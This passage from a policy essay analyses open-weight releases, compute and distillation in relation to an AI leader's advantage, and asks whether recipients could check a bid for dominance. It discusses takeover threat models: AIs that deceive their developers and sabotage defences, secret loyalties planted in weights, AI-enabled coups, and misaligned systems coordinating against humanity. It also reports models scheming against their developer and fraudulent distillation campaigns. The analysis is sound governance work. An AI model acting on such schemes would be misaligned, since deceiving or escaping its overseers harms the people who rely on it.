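### Weights, methods and compute

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, points out that no export order could have removed a model people had already downloaded, and that users can get around the model's built-in safeguards.

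Recipients still need machines to run the model on. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.7 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At one byte each, they would fill 2.7 terabytes of memory, many times what a personal computer has. So most users of a model that size will rely on a company to host it. Unlike Fable 5's customers, they can switch to another host if one cuts them off.

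Training methods include the model's design, the choice of data, the code and the many small tricks that make a large training run work. Moonshot shared some of these too. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), it published a technical report on K3 along with software for running parts of the model efficiently and for operating AI agents at scale. Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing these details. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023, and that this knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies.

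Compute is the only item on the list that the giver has less of after sharing it. Developers rarely give any to competitors. The closest example in the Fable 5 affair was Anthropic's promise of "a significant compute allocation" to support the US government's testing and research. Outsiders can also get compute against the wishes of those who control it. The White House has alleged that Moonshot bought servers containing export-restricted Nvidia chips and used more such chips in Thailand, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. If this is true, compute leaks, but each leak requires a shipment or a rental, whereas anyone can copy a set of weights for almost nothing.

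### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap by itself

Followers might catch up even if nobody shared anything, because training keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues worked out who gains from savings like these.

In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars, which buys *b* operations of computing, and the operations produce a model with performance *p*:

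*b* = f_h(*i*) and *p* = f_a(*b*), so *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)).

Here f_h is hardware efficiency and f_a is algorithm efficiency. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance needs less money and more developers can reach it. The paper calls this the access effect. A given amount of money also buys more performance, which the paper calls the performance effect. Suppose a dangerous ability appears once performance passes some threshold. The largest investors pass it first, then a company with a moderate budget, then individuals. By the time individuals pass it, the largest investors have reached higher performance.

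The curves in the paper are conceptual, so they don't show how long this takes. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes a projection that the cost of training to any given level will fall about a thousandfold in five years, which means halving about every six months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could train a model as good as the leader's about 20 months after the leader did. With a quarter of the budget, the delay would be a year.

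This also means that releasing the weights would immediately give a recipient with a tenth of the budget a model that it would otherwise have had to wait most of two years before it could train.

Pilz and colleagues discuss several factors that would widen or narrow the gap. The leaders' spending has grown faster than everyone else's, which widens it, as do hardware and algorithms that the leaders keep to themselves. Followers can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending barely improves them. But where people value a model only for beating an opponent's, as in high-speed trading, a tiny advantage can be worth a great deal. A struggle for power would be somewhat similar, so a small lead might still be dangerous even if ability has a ceiling.

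Later measurements support the order in which the paper expects developers to arrive, but suggest that followers arrive sooner than their budgets would allow. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British estimate for cyber tasks is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. With costs halving every six months, an eight-month lag would mean that the follower was spending about 40 per cent of what the leader had spent, and a four-month lag over 60 per cent. Yet according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, each of America's technology giants has a larger number of advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. The comparison is rough, because nobody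 outside these companies knows what each training run cost, but it suggests that followers are getting outside help, perhaps from published methods, other people's weights or the outputs of stronger models. The basic version of the paper's model leaves out such help by assuming that developers have only the AI systems they train themselves, though the paper discusses other routes later.

Kembery doubts that compute will remain such a barrier. He expects smaller and more efficient models, training spread over many ordinary machines, and perhaps a "slipstream effect", in which frontier AI improves algorithms so much that reaching a dangerous ability takes far less compute. These changes would strengthen the access effect, but they would shorten a leader's advantage only if the leader could not use the same improvements on its much larger stock of chips.

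### One release, or many

In the paper, if everyone has the same methods and budgets stay in the same proportion, the follower stays a fixed time behind. A recipient of the weights alone may do worse. In the following invented model, each party makes its own progress after a release, at a pace proportional to the square root of its compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace.

A leader has ten times the recipients' compute and doubles its capability every 4 months. The recipients progress more slowly by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and so double theirs every 12.6 months. When the leader publishes its best weights, the two are level. After *t* months the leader is ahead by a factor of

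2^(*t*/4 − *t*/12.6).

The release raises the recipients' capability once but doesn't change how fast it grows. Four months later, the leader's capability has doubled and the recipients' has grown by about a quarter, so the leader is 1.6 times as capable as they are. After a year, the leader's capability has grown eightfold and the recipients' has not quite doubled, which makes the ratio 4.1. The time by which the recipients lag the leader grows by about two-thirds of a month every month.

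If the leader publishes its best weights every four months, each release closes the gap, and the leader is never much more than 1.6 times ahead. If it uses each model privately for three months before releasing it, it is 1.7 times ahead on the day of a release and 2.7 times ahead just before the next. The leader also has to keep publishing, because a year after its last release it will be 4.1 times ahead, however much it shared before.

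The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months with no further release |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Leader has twice the recipients' compute | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Leader has 100 times the recipients' compute | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Pace rises with the fourth root of compute | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Half of the leader's progress comes from methods that everyone gets at once | 1.3 | 2.0 |
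| AI doubles everyone's research speed | 2.6 | 17 |
| AI doubles only the leader's research speed | 3.2 | 33 |
| Each doubling of capability speeds up research by 20 per cent | 1.7 | 9.9 |

AI that speeds up research makes the largest difference, even if the leader gives the recipients the same research assistant it uses. Both sides then work twice as fast, and the leader has to publish every two months instead of every four to keep the gap at 1.6. If the leader keeps the assistant to itself, it has to publish about every seven weeks. A doubling of speed is no longer an extreme assumption, since METR estimated a speedup of about two for Anthropic.

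In the last row of the table, progress speeds up further progress, and a fixed release schedule gradually stops holding the gap steady. With a release every four months, the gap just before each one grows from 1.7 to 2.0 to 2.5. Each release raises the recipients' level and speeds up their research, but they still have only a tenth of the compute to use it with. To hold the gap steady, the leader would have to publish more and more often as its own doubling time shortened, just when it had the most to gain by stopping. Pilz and colleagues describe the same mechanism in a footnote, where they say that a leader whose models can do research can employ more and better automated workers than anybody else.

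Sharing methods can shrink the gap or widen it, depending on who already has them. Moonshot claims that K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. Suppose, generously, that this is as good as having 2.5 times the compute. If the leader already uses such a method and publishes it, the recipients start doubling every 8 months, and the gap after a year falls from 4.1 to 2.8. If a follower invents the method and publishes it, the leader can adopt it too and apply it to ten times as many chips, which makes the gap after a year 9.5.

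This model overstates the recipients' position on the day of a release, because it compares the quality of a single copy and so treats the two sides as equal, even though the leader can run ten copies for every one of theirs. But it is too pessimistic about what happens next, because it predicts that a follower working alone will fall further behind, and that hasn't happened. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and says this has been true for several years. To keep a steady distance with a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower in the model would need more than two-thirds of its progress to come from outside. Real followers don't work in isolation, and their compute is growing too.

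The model also treats the recipients as one project. Ten separate developers, each with a tenth of the leader's compute, would together have as much compute as the leader, but each would still fall behind unless they combined their work.

### Lifting the followers and slowing the leader

A lead can shrink because the followers speed up or because the leader slows down, and a transfer of compute does both. In the same invented example, suppose the leader has ten units of compute, the recipients have one, and the leader gives them two. The gap a year after the release falls from 4.1 to 2.1. If the leader had switched those two units off instead, the gap would have been 3.3, and if the recipients had got two units from somebody else, it would have been 2.6. Most of the benefit comes from speeding up the recipients, because two units triple their compute but are only a fifth of the leader's.

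Hosted access appears to slow the leader as well, since chips that serve customers are unavailable for research. If half of the leader's compute goes to customers, its doubling time lengthens from 4 months to 5.7 and the gap after a year is 2.3. But if revenue from customers lets the leader double its total compute, it has as much for research as before it sold access, and with any more than that it pulls further ahead. Selling access on a large scale may therefore help fund the leader's advantage. The proposal's supporters need to consider what the owner does with the revenue before they count customers as evidence that power is spreading.

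Publishing weights has the opposite effect on revenue, at least in principle. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that open weights threaten the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers who value frontier capabilities will keep paying for them, and that if they switch to free models, the extra capability was not worth the price to them. That is a reasonable point about competition, but it omits the case where customers stay and pay less because a free model is nearly as good. The leader would then have less to spend on chips. Ball would regret that, though anyone afraid of a decisive advantage might welcome it. A publisher may not lose revenue at all. The same article mentions the strategy of giving away one product to create demand for another, and a company that rents out data centres could profit from free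 models.

Slowing the leader can also slow the followers if most of their progress comes from the leader's work, because they then have less to draw on. Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare Chinese AI companies to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The gap in capability might still narrow as followers get closer to the leader's latest achievements, but they wouldn't be becoming more capable on their own.

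### Distillation as unplanned sharing

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers openly distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 per cent to 45.8 per cent after the model was trained on 800,000 examples produced by the company's most powerful model.

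The method is attractive to a follower because training frontier models is slow and expensive. More than half of the computing that American companies do now goes to reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts difficult problems repeatedly and learns from its successes. A follower with only hosted access can collect the finished solutions and skip much of this search.

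Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so by its account the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly collected programming work and examples of the model using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which supplies the signal for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning that might have led to a given answer.

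When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This affects how long a lead can last, because a distiller can switch to each better model the leader sells, whereas a single release of weights gives followers only one model.

The charge that the companies broke Anthropic's terms is serious, but it rests largely on Anthropic's word. Anthropic says it identified them with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It also says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic's post describes these records but does not reproduce them. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs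 of Claude distillation*. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusation in a longer debate about how to separate fraud from standard practice.

The Chinese government replied after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. The Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry rejects the charge while arguing that the practice is common in both countries. At private meetings in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*,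 a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times.

The Reuters investigation covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. This is better evidence that distillation is widespread than any one company's complaint. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and the documents don't show that every user broke a contract.

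The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It then tightened its defences, which by its own early figures cut the amount that distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. Some distillers seem to have moved to other models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because its defences were looser. No public technical evidence supports that report, but OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated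 distillation attacks*, notes that followers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to prevent.

Distillation's effect on the lead is less clear than how often it happens. Researchers put Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to Hindustan Times, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. This is one expert's judgement, but it fits the earlier arithmetic, in which followers were closer than their spending could explain. On these figures, a follower without distillation would still be less than a year behind, so distillation would be only part of the explanation. Reuters says that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, and Anthropic argues that doing it at scale still takes advanced chips. Zhang Yiming,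 the founder of ByteDance, has reportedly warned that it can bring a company close to the frontier but not past it, according to Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*.

A leader that wants to keep its lead has good reason to pay for defences against distillation. Hindustan Times puts the cost to Anthropic at perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. In the invented model above, losing 6 per cent of its compute lengthens a leader's doubling time from 4 months to about 4.1. If Khan is right, the leader would gain several months of lead in return. Developers who share with one another to stay ahead of an outsider face the same choice, because the outsider might collect outputs through the accounts of any partner with hosted access. For someone who wants everybody to keep up with the leader, better defences would be a setback, because distillation has already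 been helping others do so.

### Kimi K3 and how close a follower can come

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later that month. K3 came close to Fable 5 on some popular tests and ranked ahead of it for web-page programming. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that a gap of six to eight months had narrowed to "a matter of weeks". Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early tests and demonstrations might overstate K3's reliability in real work.

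A week later, two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published a less flattering result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared K3 with the best American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for cyber work. In one test, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, they had to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The hardest stage of that test was making the target run any code the attacker chose.

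| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws taken to the hardest stage (of 41) | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was much better than the previous open model and completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. It had no successes at the hardest stage of exploitation, where they had twenty. These results fit the account by Pilz and colleagues, in which an ability that leading models have had for some time spreads to followers, while the newest one stays for a while with the developers who reached it first. The testers called their results preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared K3 with what those models' owners can do rather than what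 the public can do.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. Hosted models may refuse so many requests to write exploits that their outputs contain few examples to copy. If so, a follower that relies on distillation will tend to match the leader only in the capabilities the leader is willing to sell. K3 may equally have had less training on such tasks because its developer lacked compute.

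Nobody outside Moonshot knows how far K3 depended on copying. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, using an internal platform that switched between several routes of access to avoid detection. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that the training data included Claude's outputs, but it can't show how they got there. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers criticised the government for offering no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

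The dates also count against the claim about Fable 5. Because of the suspension, the public had access to it for less than three weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot might have used its outputs in a last stage of training, but they can hardly account for most of the model. Moonshot would have had far more time to use earlier versions of Claude, which it had allegedly been copying since before February. The administration still supported open weights as such, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that the distinction could let it act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general.

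K3 also showed the limits of matching a leader's model without matching its data centres. At $0.95 a task, it cost about a third as much to use as Fable 5 but only slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Insider reported that Moonshot had to stop accepting new users within days of the launch because it had run out of compute.

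## Testing whether the recipients could hold the leading project in check

Recipients with a model nearly as capable as the leader's have the means to resist it, but they must notice a bid for dominance early enough to respond. Their defences must also withstand whatever the leader can do with its remaining advantage. Finally, somebody must be able and willing to stop the leader, which takes authority, money and allies as well as AI. These conditions overlap a little, because noticing an attack late does less harm if a defence is already running.

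### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, calls a balance of power the foundation of AI safety. He rejects the hope of building one benevolent superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, because people's values conflict and a single system would have to put some people's values above others'. He would rather rely on what already restrains people and institutions, the power of others with different interests. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, even for responsible reasons, because no other system could then check the one they were building. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people raise.

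He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

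In the lawyer example, he leaves out that equal lawyers produce fair results because neither side controls the judge and the police enforce the judgment. A project seeking dominance would try to escape or take control of those institutions. The hacking example is better because people can repair their own systems without a judge, although they have to finish before somebody exploits the flaws.

Zuckerberg acknowledges the hardest case for his argument. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, one of them might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of computing. It could then outmatch everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. If nobody else improved, a project with that advantage would need only about 1 per cent of the world's compute to match the other 99 per cent.

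He suggests that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time. He also wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build so much compute that most of the world's machine intelligence keeps working on people's own goals. But more data centres alone don't solve the problem. In the example, people could direct 99 per cent of all compute and still only match a project that had the 100-fold improvement. They would need the improvement too, so whoever discovered it would have to share it quickly.

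Critics also objected to Zuckerberg's starting point. Platformer complained that he treats AI safety as a matter of who holds power, when people may be unable to control the systems at all. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who said Meta's path led to the replacement and disempowerment of people and called on governments to pause advanced AI development. Zuckerberg's essay answers that people won't give sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers must have solved the problem of making AI follow its users' interests. This is the essay's weakest step, because billions of people already use software they can't inspect, and an AI that behaves well as an assistant might behave differently once it had a chance to take power.

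Meta's commercial position has made people suspicious of the argument. In The Week's *Meta*, a round-up of press reactions, Dave Lee of Bloomberg says the company lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it has failed to build a competitive one. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, notes that Zuckerberg conspicuously did not join the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when they called for slower development in September.

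A self-interested argument can still be right, so what Meta plans to distribute matters more than its motives. Axios reported that the company was opening the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Most people, though, would get a hosted agent, either free or at a price set by auction. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what users do, but Meta could still withdraw the service. He also wants the United States to stay ahead of other countries and keep its export controls on chips, so the balance he recommends between individuals doesn't extend to rival states.

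### The open letter of July 2026

Meta was also among the 25 signatories of NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). The letter's main arguments bear on a decisive advantage in very different ways.

| Argument in the letter | Subject | Bearing on a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations can use cheaper, specialised models for routine work | Commerce | None directly |
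| Competition between makers of models, chips and applications lowers prices | Commerce | The leader may earn less |
| Customers avoid dependence on one provider | Commerce, and partly dominance | The leader can't cut off someone who has a copy |
| A few closed models create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers | Dominance | Direct, though the signatories don't discuss a takeover |
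| Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | Security | Useful against the leader if open models are comparable to its private ones |
| Many people can look for faults in an open model | Safety | Says little about the models the leader keeps private |

Most of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware to run them. Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee and Reflection make open models, and Hugging Face hosts them. Box, Replit, Perplexity and ServiceNow build products on AI models, so cheaper models would cut their costs, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would benefit in the same way. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla are non-profits, but they exist largely to promote open software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to closed models, are not on the list.

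Some evidence supports the argument about dependence. AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*, the company fed the attack logs to closed commercial tools, which treated them as potentially malicious. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Zuckerberg cites the incident as a case of open models helping to patch vulnerabilities, but The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face used the model to analyse the attack. The incident shows that a defender benefits from a copy nobody else can restrict, but not that the copy would have stopped the attack. A hosted service that made exceptions for verified defenders might have been just as useful for the analysis.

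### Noticing a bid for dominance

The leading project would seek a decisive advantage using models that recipients don't have. Recipients can study a recent open model to estimate roughly what the leader could do some months ago. To learn what it can do now, they need inspectors, informants or rivals who understand the technology well enough to infer its capabilities from indirect evidence.

Among the recipients, rival AI projects may be best placed to hold the leading one in check. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered proposals to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. They argue that while there are several projects, each has people with the expertise to recognise malpractice at the others and an incentive to expose it. A merger would remove that scrutiny. Secret loyalties,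 in which an AI serves a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone who uses it, would also be easier to hide, because fewer outsiders would know how to find them.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They call their work a rough research note and say that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. They may be wrong if one project could protect its secrets much better than several could, or if governments failed to stop competing projects from neglecting safety. They also put the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is far higher has more reason to prefer one careful project.

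Their argument supports having a handful of strong competitors, which is much less than wide distribution. Ten million people with an older model cannot see what the leader is doing in its data centre. Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, which would let it see what they are developing. But only the government would have this access, and a government can be a partner in a bid for dominance. Forethought expects that a single project would become more closely integrated with the US government than each of several projects would, making the project and the government less able to watch each other.

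Even people with good information may not agree on what it means. Kokotajlo and Davidson argued about this in 2025 while discussing AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published that April. In its darker ending, AI systems deceive the company that built them and eventually kill almost everyone. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thought such systems could appear to work on defensive technology while neglecting whatever would stop them. As a test, Davidson proposed that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising ideas and ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had missed a good one, that would be suspicious.

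Kokotajlo replied that if outside experts ranked the steps OpenAI could take to prevent a concentration of power, the company would quite plausibly not be taking any of the top ten, yet nobody treats this as proof that it is evil. He expected the same with a deceptive AI, where some people would reach the right conclusion but fail to persuade the others. Lukas Finnveden, a colleague of Davidson's, pointed out that OpenAI would probably give in to demands from the US government and most of civil society, and that a company's staff have similar power over their own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff already distrusted the system.

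The same problem would arise if people were making the bid. Buying chips, holding models back and working closely with the army all have ordinary explanations, so recipients who wait for proof may not get it until the attack begins.

### Withstanding it

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made the most detailed case that people could survive an attack by a more advanced AI. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, though by then, on the scenario's own assumptions, medicine should have cured cancer and perhaps ageing. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by that time, the second-strongest can surely put sensors,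 lamps and filters in people's buildings.

He offers rough numbers for airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, promptly telling people they are infected might cut it to a third of that, and stronger immunity could reduce it by another factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles from spreading. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or less, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it above one, so his claim holds only near the top of his range. An engineered disease might also spread more easily than measles.

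Buterin argues that these defences don't have to be perfect. An AI that already has a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it. He sets three preconditions. The leader must not control the local authorities responsible for physical security, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or dominate the flow of information so completely that people no longer want to defend themselves.

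On hacking, he accepts that a superintelligent tool for finding software bugs would be devastating if only the attacker had it. If everyone had it, developers would find the bugs before releasing their code. He admits he is more optimistic about this than most security experts. On persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI that warns them when something is manipulating them. Officials, programmers and others who make important decisions would need it most urgently. Both arguments depend on other people having AI nearly as capable as the leader's, which is why he wants the technology to spread. He doesn't think this justifies speeding up frontier development, even if the results are open.

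Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, questioned whether anyone would build the defences in time. He asked where people could find an AI that talks others out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. The example is fair because existing models might have provided this defence, and nobody was stopping people from building it.

Kokotajlo thought the lag was the greater difficulty. If the defending AIs were six months behind during a fast takeoff, he feared they would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would have been more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a careful company back by more than that. Alexander similarly thought, in his essay on AI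 2027, that open models would be too far behind to matter. By current estimates, open-weight models lag by roughly four to eight months, which is closer to the six months Kokotajlo feared than to the three he was more hopeful about.

Davidson replied that six months makes little difference if a takeover requires physical infrastructure that takes years to build. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden defeat, but slow construction delays the defender as well. In a hypothetical case where the leader needs 24 months to prepare an attack and the defender starts six months later, the defender has 18 months to get ready, so it survives only if its preparations take at least a quarter less time than the attack's. Defences built beforehand avoid this problem, which supports Buterin's preference for "armor the sheep" over hunting down every wolf. Kokotajlo pointed out, though, that societies hunt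 murderers because they can't give everyone body armour.

To keep the lag short, Forethought proposes a rule that would require the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models that took a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. In the catch-up model, a fixed release schedule let the gap widen as progress sped up. With a fixed ratio, the lag gets shorter as progress speeds up. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold in a year, competitors can buy the equivalent of its best model from a year ago, and if it grows tenfold in two months, the lag falls to two months.

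Hadshar and Davidson think measures like this, together with outside oversight and cheap hosted access to models near the frontier, could make the risk of a decisive advantage very low. They may be right as long as governments can still enforce such a rule. Enforcement would require someone to measure the leader's effective compute and make it sell, so the rule prevents a dangerous lead from forming but would do little against a leader that already had one.

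### Acting against it

A leading project that fails once can try again, so somebody eventually has to take away its advantage. A court or regulator could order it to stop, a supplier could refuse it chips or electricity, and a government could seize its data centres. These steps require institutions that the project doesn't control and that don't depend on its AI to function. Buterin worries that governments might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", a large security contractor that signed the July letter, instead of combining local and open-source technology.

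Until now, would-be dictators have needed many people to cooperate, and a coup can fail if soldiers or officials refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that other people rely on. A small group could also keep the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to itself, and use it to gain power until a coup became possible.

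Sharing mostly addresses the problem of exclusive access. If legislators, courts and opposition parties have AI planners and hackers as good as the president's, the president can't easily outmanoeuvre them. Sharing does much less about an army of machines with one commander, because citizens with excellent AI advisers still wouldn't control weapons, factories or data centres. The paper therefore also recommends rules on how governments use AI and several independent suppliers for critical systems.

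Some recipients might prefer to join the leading project. Zuckerberg observes that people always want the most advanced models, which makes even a two-month lead very valuable, so customers may drift towards the leader for ordinary business reasons, without thinking of it as a political choice. Kokotajlo imagined the first superintelligences preventing rivals by arranging mergers or by driving other companies out of business with better products. Few independent projects might be left by the time anyone wanted to resist.

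Fear could also lead recipients to give in to the leader. Suppose a recipient expects to keep 30 per cent of what it values if it joins the leader, all of it if resistance succeeds and nothing if resistance fails. It will resist only if it thinks the chance of success is above 30 per cent. That chance depends on how many others resist, so recipients who all want to stop the leader may still give in because each expects the others to.

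The best reply is that the leader's offer is less valuable than it seems, because nothing obliges the leader to keep its promises to those who helped it once it has a decisive advantage. Recipients who understand this have more reason to resist early, while the leader still needs their help. An alliance formed in advance would give each of them more confidence that the others would resist too.

### When many copies amount to one check

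Recipients who all run the same model are not independent checks on the leading project. Anyone who finds a way to disable or mislead one copy can probably do it to the others. If the developer hid a loyalty in the weights before publishing them, every copy would contain it. If training gave the model goals of its own, the copies would share those too, and they might act together. This is no longer purely hypothetical, since Platformer refers to revelations that one company's models had schemed against it on secret message boards.

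Suppose ten recipients each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a bid for dominance. If their failures are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. But if a fault in the model they share accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points, all ten will miss it about 30 per cent of the time. Adding a thousand more recipients with the same model would hardly change that.

Abram Demski, who does theoretical research on AI, thought competing companies might have the same problem. He argued, in the thread where Kokotajlo replied to Buterin, that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. He also noted that an AI can start to act like another AI whose outputs are in its training data. Distillation is a deliberate way to produce this effect, so it has probably made followers' models more like the leader's. Kimi K3's tendency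 to call itself Claude is a small sign of this.

Zuckerberg answers that agents will differ because each will adopt its user's goals, and he would like several frontier laboratories whose models have different values. Different laboratories would probably help more than different users. A recipient can retrain a model to pursue new goals and still leave in place a fault that nobody has found. A developer that starts from its own data and methods is more likely to avoid that fault.

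Different systems might also cooperate against people. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences (ones whose goals conflict with people's), with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the resources. Another commenter, GideonF, replied that one of them might do better by siding with humanity in return for perhaps 80 per cent of all future resources than by splitting them three ways. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Finnveden agreed that his conclusion was uncertain but doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

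Davidson concluded from Buterin's argument that the outlook is better if at least one capable system is trustworthy. If defenders can survive with slightly weaker AI, the world may survive even if only one laboratory solves alignment. He took this as a reason to keep several projects rather than merge them, since a merger would make everyone depend on one laboratory's success.

### Deterrence by sabotage

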